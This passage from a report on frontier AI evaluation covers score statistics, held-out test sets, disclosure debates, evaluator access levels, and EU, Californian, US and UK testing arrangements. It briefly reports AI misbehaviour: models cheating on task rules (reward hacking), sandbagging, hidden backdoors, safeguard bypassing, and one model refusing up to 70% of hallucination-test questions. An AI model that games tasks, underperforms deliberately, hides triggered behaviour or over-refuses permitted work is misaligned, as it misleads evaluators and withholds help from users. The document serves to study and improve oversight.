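and the rival's lead of 4 points has an interval of about −6 to 14. The rival could be much better or somewhat worse.

A reader who wants to compare two models should calculate the uncertainty in the difference between their scores. Checking whether the models' intervals overlap leads to the same conclusion here but fails in other cases, as *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains. A rival with 94 correct answers would have an interval of 87.5% to 97.2%, which overlaps the first model's. But the interval for its 11-point lead would be about 2 to 20 points,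 so chance alone would be an unlikely explanation.

If both models answered the same questions, item-level results (a record of which questions each model got right) allow a sharper comparison. McNemar's test ignores the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. If the models are equally good, each remaining question is like a coin toss between them. Take a rival that scores 89. The totals alone give a p-value of about 0.22, which is the chance of a gap at least this large between equally good models. The item-level results might show that the rival got six questions right that the first model missed, and lost none. The p-value is then

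$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 0.03$$

and the rival is probably better. The same totals could also come from 12 wins and 6 losses, which give about 0.24. For the rival with 87, even four wins and no losses give only 0.125, so no pattern of answers on this test would establish its superiority.

This affects published rankings too. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed the scores of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after a correction for 36 comparisons. Only the total scores were public, so Chandrahas had to treat the models as if they had answered separate samples of questions. A paired test might have found some of those gaps significant, because questions hard for one model tend to be hard for others.

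An institute can publish item-level results without revealing its questions. A list of question numbers marked right or wrong is enough for McNemar's test, provided everyone uses the same numbering, and an attacker would learn almost nothing about virology from it.

### Holding questions back

Even harmless test questions need protection from contamination, which happens when a model is trained on the questions later used to test it. To check for this, the tester divides the questions at random, publishes one part and never publishes the other, called the held-out set. The tester then runs new models on both parts. A model that does much better on the public part was probably trained on it.

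The contamination formula, *s* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*, then becomes a measuring tool. The public part gives *s*, the held-out part gives an estimate of *p*, and the share of public answers that the model has memorised is

$$c = \frac{s - p}{1 - p}$$

A model that scores 58% on the public questions and 40% on the held-out ones has memorised about 30% of the public answers. With only 50 held-out questions, the Wilson interval for the 40% score is 28% to 54%, so the memorised share could be anywhere from 9% to 42%, even if the public score were exact. With 500 held-out questions, that range narrows to 25% to 35%.

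The Canadian guidance leaves open how much of a test to withhold, noting that evaluators are still debating it. Publishing half of a test is risky because developers can use the released questions to generate similar ones for training. Scores may then rise on the withheld questions too, and the gap between scores on the two halves will understate how much this training has inflated them. The Canadian institute therefore thinks the risk falls substantially only if evaluators withhold a large proportion of the questions.

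If test questions are kept private, nobody else can repeat the test, or notice that a question is ambiguous or its official answer wrong. McCaslin and colleagues point out that even a very detailed report may not make a result replicable if the test, the tools or the version of the model is private. A second institute could audit the questions in confidence, or write a new set by the same published procedure and see whether the models rank in the same order. That would check the finding but not the exact score. Testers can also publish old questions once they have replacements, which lets outsiders find past mistakes. The Canadian institute considers impartial third parties, including the Network's members, well suited to keeping held-out sets, but this leaves everyone else dependent on the few bodies that hold the questions.

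### The argument over publishing capability information

In 2023 the dispute over publishing test results was largely about whether it would speed up AI development. Some people who feared an AI catastrophe worried that showing what models could do would attract investment and bring dangerous systems sooner. Paul Christiano (2023), who had helped set up ARC Evals, the testing group that later became METR, disagreed in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He wanted evaluators to share tasks, results and even small improvements in the design of agents (language models with software that lets them carry out a task in steps).

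He mainly argued that underestimating models is dangerous. A developer that thinks its model is weak will guard it poorly, and governments respond largely to the capabilities they know about. Publication would teach the people driving progress less, because they work with the models every day.

Christiano also thought that faster progress now would partly pay for itself, since it uses up easy improvements that would otherwise come later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back half a day later on, when a day of preparation would be worth about twice as much:

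$$-1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 0$$

By those numbers, the acceleration does no net harm. Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing capability information were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration. ARC Evals was more cautious, and when it described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude that August, it left out the transcripts and the details of its agents. Christiano thought it should eventually share considerably more.

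Later evidence undercuts one of his supporting arguments. He considered agents an unusually safe kind of AI because people can follow their steps, and he thought they could become as useful as humans before serious reward hacking (scoring well by cheating) appeared. But every model in AISI's 2026 cheating study sometimes tried to break the rules of its tasks. This weakens the case for sharing improvements to agents, but it doesn't affect the argument that outsiders learn more from published results than developers do.

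His estimate is also little help in judging the risk from attackers, because he was weighing better understanding against faster progress, mainly with AI takeover in mind. It can't settle whether an institute should publish its virology prompts, and much of the later debate has been about such cases. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous ones could be sensitive to share. The two are hard to separate in the invented test, because the same prompts both measure the model's knowledge and bring it out. Many of the experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum wanted to publish elicitation methods, but there was no consensus, so the Forum kept the methods to trusted networks. It suggested that evaluators could tell the public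 how many hours they had spent on elicitation, or which general techniques they had used.

The choice of default matters most when nobody knows how dangerous a detail is. Suppose publishing a method would bring other researchers 10 units of benefit and its misuse would do 1,000 units of harm. Publication is worthwhile if the chance of misuse is below 1%. Testers who can only estimate that chance at between 0.1% and 5% will tend to publish if their default is openness, and to withhold if their default is to require high confidence that publication is safe.

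Supporters of openness point out that withholding information as a precaution can protect companies as well as the public. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, and Volkswagen, which manipulated its emissions tests. Such cases give outsiders good reason to demand evidence, but a third party could have examined it without publishing every detail.

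A harder problem for the precautionary approach is that its tiers depend on results. Under the Forum's scheme, researchers who find that a model has crossed a danger threshold may keep most of the potentially harmful information private. Some experts also want more openness than usual when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Each choice is sensible, but together they would mean that reassuring results are published in detail while alarming ones stay vague. Readers might also start to treat a missing detail as a bad sign. An evaluator can reduce both effects by deciding before the test what it will publish regardless of the result.

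Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose disclosure rules for reviews in which outside evaluators work inside a developer. They compare publishing nothing, stating only that the review took place, publishing a summary, and publishing a detailed report. A bare statement could create false confidence, because readers may take the review as a sign that the company's practices are sound. They recommend detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer could redact narrow categories of sensitive information but could not redact a finding just because it looks bad, and the evaluator would say whether any redaction affected the conclusions.

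Existing reports only partly meet this standard. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, explained the significance of the redactions in their 2026 report on an incident at OpenAI. But their agreement with OpenAI let the company remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the review's scope and terms. METR's broader *Frontier Risk Report* left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

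Thurnherr's suggestion to wait for a model's release before sharing results has become harder to defend. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. A model can cause harm during internal use, so partners who must wait for its release learn of the danger late.

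In a recent case involving unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They told the public that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Instead of technical details, they gave the public practical advice to move to the new standards sooner.

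Partial disclosure may have had a downside. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. Companies could not tell from the statement which of their systems were exposed, which probably made the uncertainty worse. Naming the algorithms would have helped them, but it would also have shown attackers where to look.

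## How governments and outside evaluators get access to models and results

Evaluators need access to a model before they can produce results. If the model is closed, meaning it stays on the developer's servers, the developer usually decides what outside evaluators can do with it, what information they get about it and how long they have access.

### What access consists of

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed a common vocabulary for these decisions. It reviewed published evaluation reports, past access arrangements and research on open-weight models, and divided access into model access, information about the model, and time to evaluate it.

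With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the model's responses. This can still go well beyond what a customer gets. The developer may provide a version without safety training, let the evaluator switch off the safety filters, or show the chain of thought, the text a model writes while reasoning towards an answer. This extra access helps an evaluator tell whether a model that fails a dangerous task lacks the ability or is refusing.

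Black-box tests are better at finding a danger than at ruling one out. Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer to one in 1,000 prompts of a certain kind. An evaluator who tries *n* random prompts will miss the problem with probability

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1000}\right)^n$$

which is 37% for 1,000 prompts and still 5% for 3,000. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular phrase sets off, may escape any number of random prompts.

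Grey-box access gives the evaluator a limited view of the model's internals and some control over it. For example, the evaluator may fine-tune the model (train it further) on its own data, which can bring out harmful behaviour that ordinary prompts miss. It may also read log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next token. These make scores more precise. Suppose that a model answers question *i* correctly with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, and that the evaluator asks each of *n* randomly chosen questions once. The variance of the average score is

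$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{n}+\frac{\operatorname{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{n}$$

The first term comes from the choice of questions and the second from the randomness in the model's answers. Log-probabilities give *p<sub>i</sub>* directly, so the second term disappears. If the model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions in the pool and a 30% chance on the rest, the standard error on a 100-question test falls from 4.9 points to 3.0. Without log-probabilities, the evaluator would need about 270 questions to get the same standard error. The method suits short answers, such as the letter in a multiple-choice test. It helps less when a model reasons at length first, because the probability of the final answer then depends on the reasoning the model happened to produce.

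White-box access lets evaluators inspect and change everything inside the model. They can then look for signs of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) or alter the model's internal states to draw out behaviour that no prompt produced. These methods have worked on open models, but according to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not yet tried them on closed ones. Their value for the most capable closed models is therefore inferred from results on open models.

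A developer can share information about its training data, the settings of the released system, its own test results and its safeguards. Evaluators sometimes get very little of this. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Giving such a statement takes little effort and reveals no secrets, but METR could not check it.

Evaluators also often have little time. AISI and Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour by models, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In three weeks or less, evaluators can run tests they already have but usually can't build new ones or repeat those that failed. Longer access ties up the developer's staff and may delay the release. The developer may also keep changing the model, so the evaluators end up testing a different version from the one it sells.

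More access of one kind only partly makes up for a lack of another. An evaluator who has only a week won't finish reading a thousand pages of internal reports, and even a full description of the training data may not reveal a backdoor.

### Three proposed levels

Charnock and colleagues combined the three parts into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it:

| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer reveals | Time | What the evaluator can find out |
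|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query the model, with or without safeguards, and read its chain of thought | System prompt, topics in the training data, safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Obvious dangers and weaknesses |
| AL2 | Fine-tune the model, read log-probabilities and see how the safety filters respond | Tool and sampling settings, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Better estimates of ability, specific weaknesses in safeguards |
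| AL3 | Inspect and change the model's internals, test the filters separately | Contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Hidden abilities, sandbagging, whether the developer's own results hold up |

They suggested AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for a large jump in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the result.

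Evaluators have often had less access than even AL1 provides. The week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far short of the 20 business days, and AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless considered AL2 "clearly within reach". OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the UK and US institutes several versions of their safety filters, and explained how these worked and where they were known to fail, to help the institutes find further weaknesses.

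Definitions of the access levels are already starting to diverge. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopted the three levels but put the raw chain of thought and the system prompt in AL2, where Charnock and colleagues had put both in AL1. A developer that promises "AL1 access" could therefore mean access with or without these two items. Until people agree on the definitions, evaluators should list what they received as well as naming a level.

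### What each kind of access adds to the risk

Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three workshops in late 2025. They consulted 39 experts in all, including staff of AI companies and evaluators. Their matrix rates how much each kind of access would help somebody do harm. A high rating means that the access is a main route to the harm, a medium one that it helps considerably, and a low one that its contribution is small or indirect. These are the ratings for five of the eight risks:

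| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| System settings | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
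| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Test data and results | – | Low | Medium | High | – |
| Connected tools | – | – | Medium | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Even black-box access carries some risk, because someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train a copy on them. Read access could let someone steal the weights. Permission to change the model is the riskiest kind of access, since an attacker could remove its safeguards or plant a backdoor. Much of that danger goes away if the evaluator works on an isolated copy that the developer later deletes. Hurel and colleagues recommend isolated fine-tuning as one control.

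Developers can use the matrix to start deciding what to guard, but not to decide whether to refuse access. It rates how useful access would be to an attacker without estimating how likely an attack is. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and some of the threats hypothetical. Most of their real examples don't involve evaluators. The closest is from 2023, when Meta gave LLaMA to approved researchers and the full model appeared on a file-sharing network. Those researchers received the weights, whereas most evaluators send queries to a model that stays on the developer's servers. Google supported the project, and AI companies have an interest in how risky outside access looks, though Hurel and colleagues argue for more access with better protection.

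Security protections determine an evaluator's working conditions. Hurel and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, physical security keys, logs of every session, and secure enclaves, which are isolated computing environments where an evaluator can run tests without copying the weights. They make the developer responsible for all technical controls, and both sides responsible for most of the procedures and contract terms. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time, and that such tools must become more efficient on large computations.

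Some protections for the developer, such as logging every session, create problems for the evaluator. The developer will see the evaluator's private questions in the logs, and could train on them or recognise them in later tests. The contract should forbid the developer from using the questions in these ways, just as it forbids the evaluator from copying the model. It should also specify in advance what the evaluator may publish.

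### Access by agreement

The UK set up AISI in 2023. Since then, leading developers have let it test models before release, though no law requires them to. AISI assessed 30 models in its first two years, according to Hurel and colleagues. The US government signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. In May 2026, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the government had added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and updated the two older ones.

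Developers have reasons to take part. The institutes can draw on secret government knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, and good test results reassure customers. A developer may also hope that cooperation will make stricter laws seem unnecessary.

An agreement between companies and institutes can include terms that legislators would not think to require, such as providing several versions of a safety filter. However, the developer can still choose which model to submit and when, so the institute depends on the developer's goodwill.

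### Duties to report under European and Californian law

The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. If a model could pose large-scale ("systemic") risks, its developer must evaluate it, including by attacking its safeguards, and reduce those risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the Act still binds companies that don't sign.

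A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter must give the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report describes the model, the risk assessments and the safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also include any available reports from outside evaluators. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication would help people assess or reduce systemic risks.

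The developer must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than a comparable one that has already met the Code's conditions, or the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception could matter a lot because few organisations can test for weapons-related abilities.

The Code calls for "appropriate" access, and the only detail it gives is that at least 20 business days suits most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues matched their access levels to the Code's wording, reading "best practice" as AL1, "the state of the art" as AL2 and "more innovative" methods as AL3. They acknowledge that other readings are possible.

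The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand information and, if that is insufficient, access to the model to conduct its own evaluation. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers must ensure that models on the market before August 2025 comply by 2 August 2027.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. When such a company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much third-party evaluators took part. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment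 of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. The company may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains the redactions and keeps the full text for five years. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

| Route | Who tests | Who gets the results | When | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US agreements | The national institute | The developer and the institute, which may publish some | Before release, if the developer agrees | No penalty |
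| EU law and Code | The developer and evaluators it chooses; the AI Office can also demand access | The AI Office; at most a summary for the public | By the time the model goes on the market | Fines |
| SB 53 | The developer | The public, in summary | By the time of release | Fines |

California's law gives the public information that it might otherwise never see, but it doesn't give outside evaluators the right to test models. A company that used no outside evaluators can just report that it used none. The EU goes further by requiring outside evaluation in many cases, although the developer picks the evaluators. In both places, much of the reported evidence comes from the company it could harm most. Independent pre-release tests can find what the company missed, so the voluntary agreements are valuable even where reporting is compulsory.

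### The American testing framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It created a clearinghouse for software flaws and gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, which the government would help to select. The order states that these testing and access provisions do not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

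The 30 days are a maximum, whereas the Code's 20 business days, or about four weeks, are meant as a minimum. The 30 days end when the first outside partners receive the model, so the public release could come much later. The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge. It doesn't name CAISI, but it gives a consulting role to the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of.

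Participation was officially voluntary, but developers were already under pressure. That same month, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict a release before the framework was ready. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model". Anthropic had already revoked access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of a Commerce Department directive. By July, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) reported that the administration dictated which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden also warned, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, that developers who stayed out might be at a disadvantage in winning government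 contracts or being chosen as trusted partners.

A White House official said the agencies finished the framework by the August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The review applies only to closed models (TechCentral.ie, 2026, *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*). This limit is odd because testing before release matters at least as much for open models. A developer can restrict a closed model after finding a problem but can't recall an open model's weights once people have downloaded them.

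The government did not publish the framework. In September it reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act. But it later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The existing US centre, CAISI, had also suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, reported that officials had recently asked the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, to report informally to an office of the White House. Two former officials described the arrangement anonymously. Critics feared that the White House might alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry,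 while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. The story gives no example of an altered finding, but with publication stopped, outsiders would have trouble noticing one. The centre had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

On 29 September, Trump and leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration had not said how it would monitor them, according to the Associated Press. Some deadlines followed on 3 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

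An auditor inside a company could see far more than a tester who only sends prompts, if the auditor's contract allows it. But minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The first auditors may therefore have to agree on the scope of their work before they know what to check. The companies also choose and pay the auditors, so the audits will depend on standards for evaluators' independence.

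### How much of the framework needs to be secret

Secrecy keeps the tests away from attackers and out of training data. It also guards against risks specific to this framework. A developer that knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it, and a foreign government could use the tests to work out which attacks American agencies know about.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, accepts that the government should classify details that would help attackers, but objects to hiding everything else. Citing an Axios report, it says that the government will not reveal which companies take part, what criteria it uses, who the trusted partners are or how it reaches its decisions. Without this information, outsiders can't judge whether the evaluators are competent or whether a company won approval through political connections, and a company that fails can't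 show the public that the government treated it unfairly. Cato argues that a hidden testing regime can't give people confidence in models, which it sees as the purpose of testing.

The executive order is mostly about protecting computer systems, rather than building public confidence. A secret test can still help protect them if it leads a developer to fix a safeguard or gives banks and hospitals time to repair their software. The tests could therefore be useful to the government and still give everyone else little reason to trust a model.

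Cato is right that the government could publish the definition of a covered model, at least in general terms. An attacker would learn almost nothing from "a model that can break into a defended corporate network without human help". The government could also publish how many models it had tested and how many it had designated as covered. Publishing the list of trusted partners would be riskier, because thieves could learn which organisations hold an unreleased model and might be easier to steal from than its developer. The government could withhold those names until the model's general release.

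### Britain loses its early access and gets it back

In September 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI and announced that it was available only to a group of American organisations. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) describes this as part of a pattern, because Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models*). Asked why, a senior American official said "Because they're American companies", and also said that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

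The security argument has some merit, because a model that finds new software flaws would put American systems at risk if it leaked. But AISI is an experienced tester from an allied country, and excluding it could mean missing dangers that the American reviewers overlook. The request was formally only for a delay, but if the American review lasted until a model's release, AISI could not test the model beforehand.

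On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, repeats the newspaper's account that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the reversal behind the scenes, and that it covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, relies on the same Telegraph report. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters when the story was published.

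After the reversal, American developers could share models with AISI again without displeasing the White House, though they were not obliged to. Before September, AISI seemed to depend mainly on its relationships with developers, which it could maintain by doing useful work and keeping their secrets. The dispute showed that it also needed the US government's consent, which it could lose through no fault of its own. AISI lost that consent despite its large budget and long record of testing. But diplomacy apparently restored access in less than three weeks, much faster than Parliament could have passed a law.

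A British law could make pre-release testing a condition of selling a model in the UK. That would give AISI more power over a reluctant developer, but it would help less with a developer whose own government had told it to wait. That developer could obey both governments by delaying the model's British release. The EU's AI Office could face a similar conflict despite its power to impose fines, since the US government can restrict foreigners' access to American models. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that it had earlier blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

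## Testing designed and run jointly by companies, governments and researchers

An evaluator with access to a model still needs to know what to test it for. AISI's staff can run a model against a simulated company network, but they would need help to find out whether a hospital's chatbot misleads patients. Doctors know which answers are dangerous, and the hospital knows what its patients ask. In a co-produced test, these people work together from the start, but any of them can hold up the work, so they need to settle some matters early.

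### A hospital chatbot

A hypothetical hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions after they go home from surgery. If a patient describes a warning sign, such as a painful, swollen calf, the chatbot should tell them to get medical help at once. A software company developed the chatbot, a national regulator oversees medical software, and a university team specialises in testing.

The partners start with the decision that the test should inform. For example, a hospital may need to decide whether to launch a chatbot, launch it with a nurse checking every answer, or drop it. MLCommons (2025), an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, started the same way for a meeting of 34 organisations. It asked its community to imagine they had to approve the launch of an AI agent that could place orders or issue refunds, and to work out which evaluations they would need.

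The decision determines how large the test must be. Suppose the partners agree that the hospital will do without nurse checks only if the chatbot misses fewer than one emergency in 500. They want at most a 5% chance that a chatbot with exactly that failure rate gets through *n* emergency questions without a mistake:

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{500}\right)^n \le 0.05$$

This requires about 1,500 questions. If the testers had asked only whether the chatbot was "safe", they would have had no reason to prefer 1,500 questions to 100.

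They then divide the work, and each partner's contribution also gives it a way to block the test:

| Partner | What it contributes | How it can block or weaken the test |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital (deployer) | Patients' real questions, clinicians to judge the answers | Refuses to release the questions, or needs its clinicians elsewhere |
| Software company (developer) | The chatbot, its settings and logs, repairs | Changes the chatbot halfway through, or insists on approving the report |
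| Regulator | The safety standard, complaints about similar products | Stays out because it may have to rule on the product later |
| University | Test design, statistics, an outside reading of the results | Waits months for ethics approval, or holds results back for a journal |

The partners next agree on the terms of access and confidentiality. Patients' questions stay on the hospital's computers, with names removed. The developer doesn't see the questions, and it keeps one version of the chatbot unchanged until the test ends. A single agreement among all four partners is simpler than six separate contracts, one for each pair, which might contradict one another.

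That agreement should also cover publication, since nobody yet knows whom the results will embarrass. Suppose that each of the four partners has a veto and would accept an awkward report 90% of the time. If they decide independently, the chance that all four accept is

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

and a third of the awkward reports never appear, even though every partner is fairly open-minded.

The university now writes the protocol, which lists the questions, the chatbot's settings, the scoring rules and the result that would lead to each decision. Two clinicians will judge every answer separately, which takes 100 hours in total at two minutes an answer. The hospital may prefer to have an AI model screen the answers and send only the suspicious ones to clinicians. If the screening model fails to flag one in five missed emergencies, the test needs about 1,870 questions, rather than 1,500, to provide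 the same assurance.

A trial run with 50 questions may show that some official answers are out of date because the hospital has changed its advice. The partners correct those answers and run the full test. The university then reads a sample of conversations to check the scores.

Next, the developer reads the draft report and might point out that the university had switched off a tool that patients will have. The university should then correct or rerun that part. But the developer can't soften the finding that "the chatbot missed four emergencies" or delete the advice to keep nurse checks. If it disagrees with a conclusion, it can publish a reply.

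After publication, the hospital keeps the questions, the scoring tools and two employees who know how to use them. Those employees can rerun the test when the developer updates the chatbot, and the regulator can recommend the protocol to other hospitals. If the partners skip this step, they are left with only a report on a version of the chatbot that patients may stop using within months.

### Who made the decisions in real projects

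Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes how they paired organisations that had deployed generative AI with specialist testing firms. Each application had to be live or on its way to going live, and its tester could not have built or deployed it. The pilot matched 17 deployers with 16 testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places.

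The organisers released their findings and 17 case studies on 29 May 2025. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* reports that the effort involved more than 100 participants and "hundreds of hours". If that means 200 to 900 hours, each test took 12 to 53 hours on average. It is unclear whose time the organisers counted, and they gave no financial cost.

According to Singapore's Economic Development Board, one lesson from the pilot was that testing still needs human experts at every stage, from designing the right tests to interpreting the results. The pilot also contributed to voluntary testing guidelines. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists the four risks they cover: hallucination (made-up answers), undesirable content, disclosure of data, and vulnerability to attack. It also describes plans to continue the collaboration, perhaps as an "assurance clinic", and the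 first members of the next group had already joined.

The pilot shows that deployers and testers from several countries can finish such work within four months. It is weaker evidence that pairing deployers with testers produces better tests, because nobody tested the same applications without a partner for comparison. The organisers also wanted to help create a market in AI testing, so they had a reason to present the pilot as a success.

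In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the models' usual external safeguards relaxed. They published separate reports that August, both titled *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse more readily than its own models, while OpenAI's o3 did as well as Anthropic's models or better. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed the right instructions when a developer's and a user's conflicted, but refused up to 70% of the questions in its hallucination tests. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made more things up.

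These models are now old, and neither company published the cost of the exercise. The results are still useful because each company admitted that its rival did better on some tests. OpenAI warned against treating the scores as exact comparisons, since each company knew its own models much better than the other's. The two companies didn't design the tests together, so they were exchanging services rather than co-producing an evaluation. They also controlled both the questions and the reports, and no outsider was involved who could have asked about a risk that neither wanted to examine.

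In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, runs an AI consortium of companies, universities and civil-society groups. NIST founded it in February 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 200 members. Members sign a cooperative research agreement with NIST and contribute expertise, data, models or equipment. NIST sets the agenda, which can change with the government. In March 2025, *Wired* reported that a revised agreement had dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and had added the reduction of "ideological bias". A large membership helps NIST consult widely, but it doesn't show that members test together, because an organisation can join without running a test.

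OpenAI planned to release the weights of its gpt-oss model, so it wanted to know whether a criminal could retrain the model for biological or cyber attacks. As OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains, few organisations outside the major AI companies can run such large experiments, so OpenAI ran them itself and asked outsiders to review the methods and results over several weeks. It changed the experiments in response and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others.

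| Project | Who set the question | Who ran the test | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore pilot | Deployers and testers, within the organisers' rules | Testing firms, with deployers' help | The organisers |
| OpenAI–Anthropic exercise | Each company, for its rival's models | Each company | Each company, for its own findings |
| NIST consortium | NIST, with advice from members | Depends on the project | NIST, for its own guidance |
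| gpt-oss review | OpenAI | OpenAI; outsiders reviewed the work | OpenAI |

Outsiders can also work inside a company. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in 2026 to investigate an incident, but they couldn't query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data, according to Charnock and colleagues.

### AEF-1 and the right to publish

The AI Evaluator Forum (AEF), a group of twelve research organisations, has tried to define what an outside evaluator needs to work independently. Transluce, a research non-profit, founded and chairs the group, which published its AEF-1 standard on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*.

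*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main conditions for independent evaluation. The evaluator must at least be able to send the model any questions it chooses, and ideally can also examine the model's internals. It needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. The AEF-1 standard is little help to an evaluator that can't get access, because it assumes the evaluator already has enough access to run an assessment.

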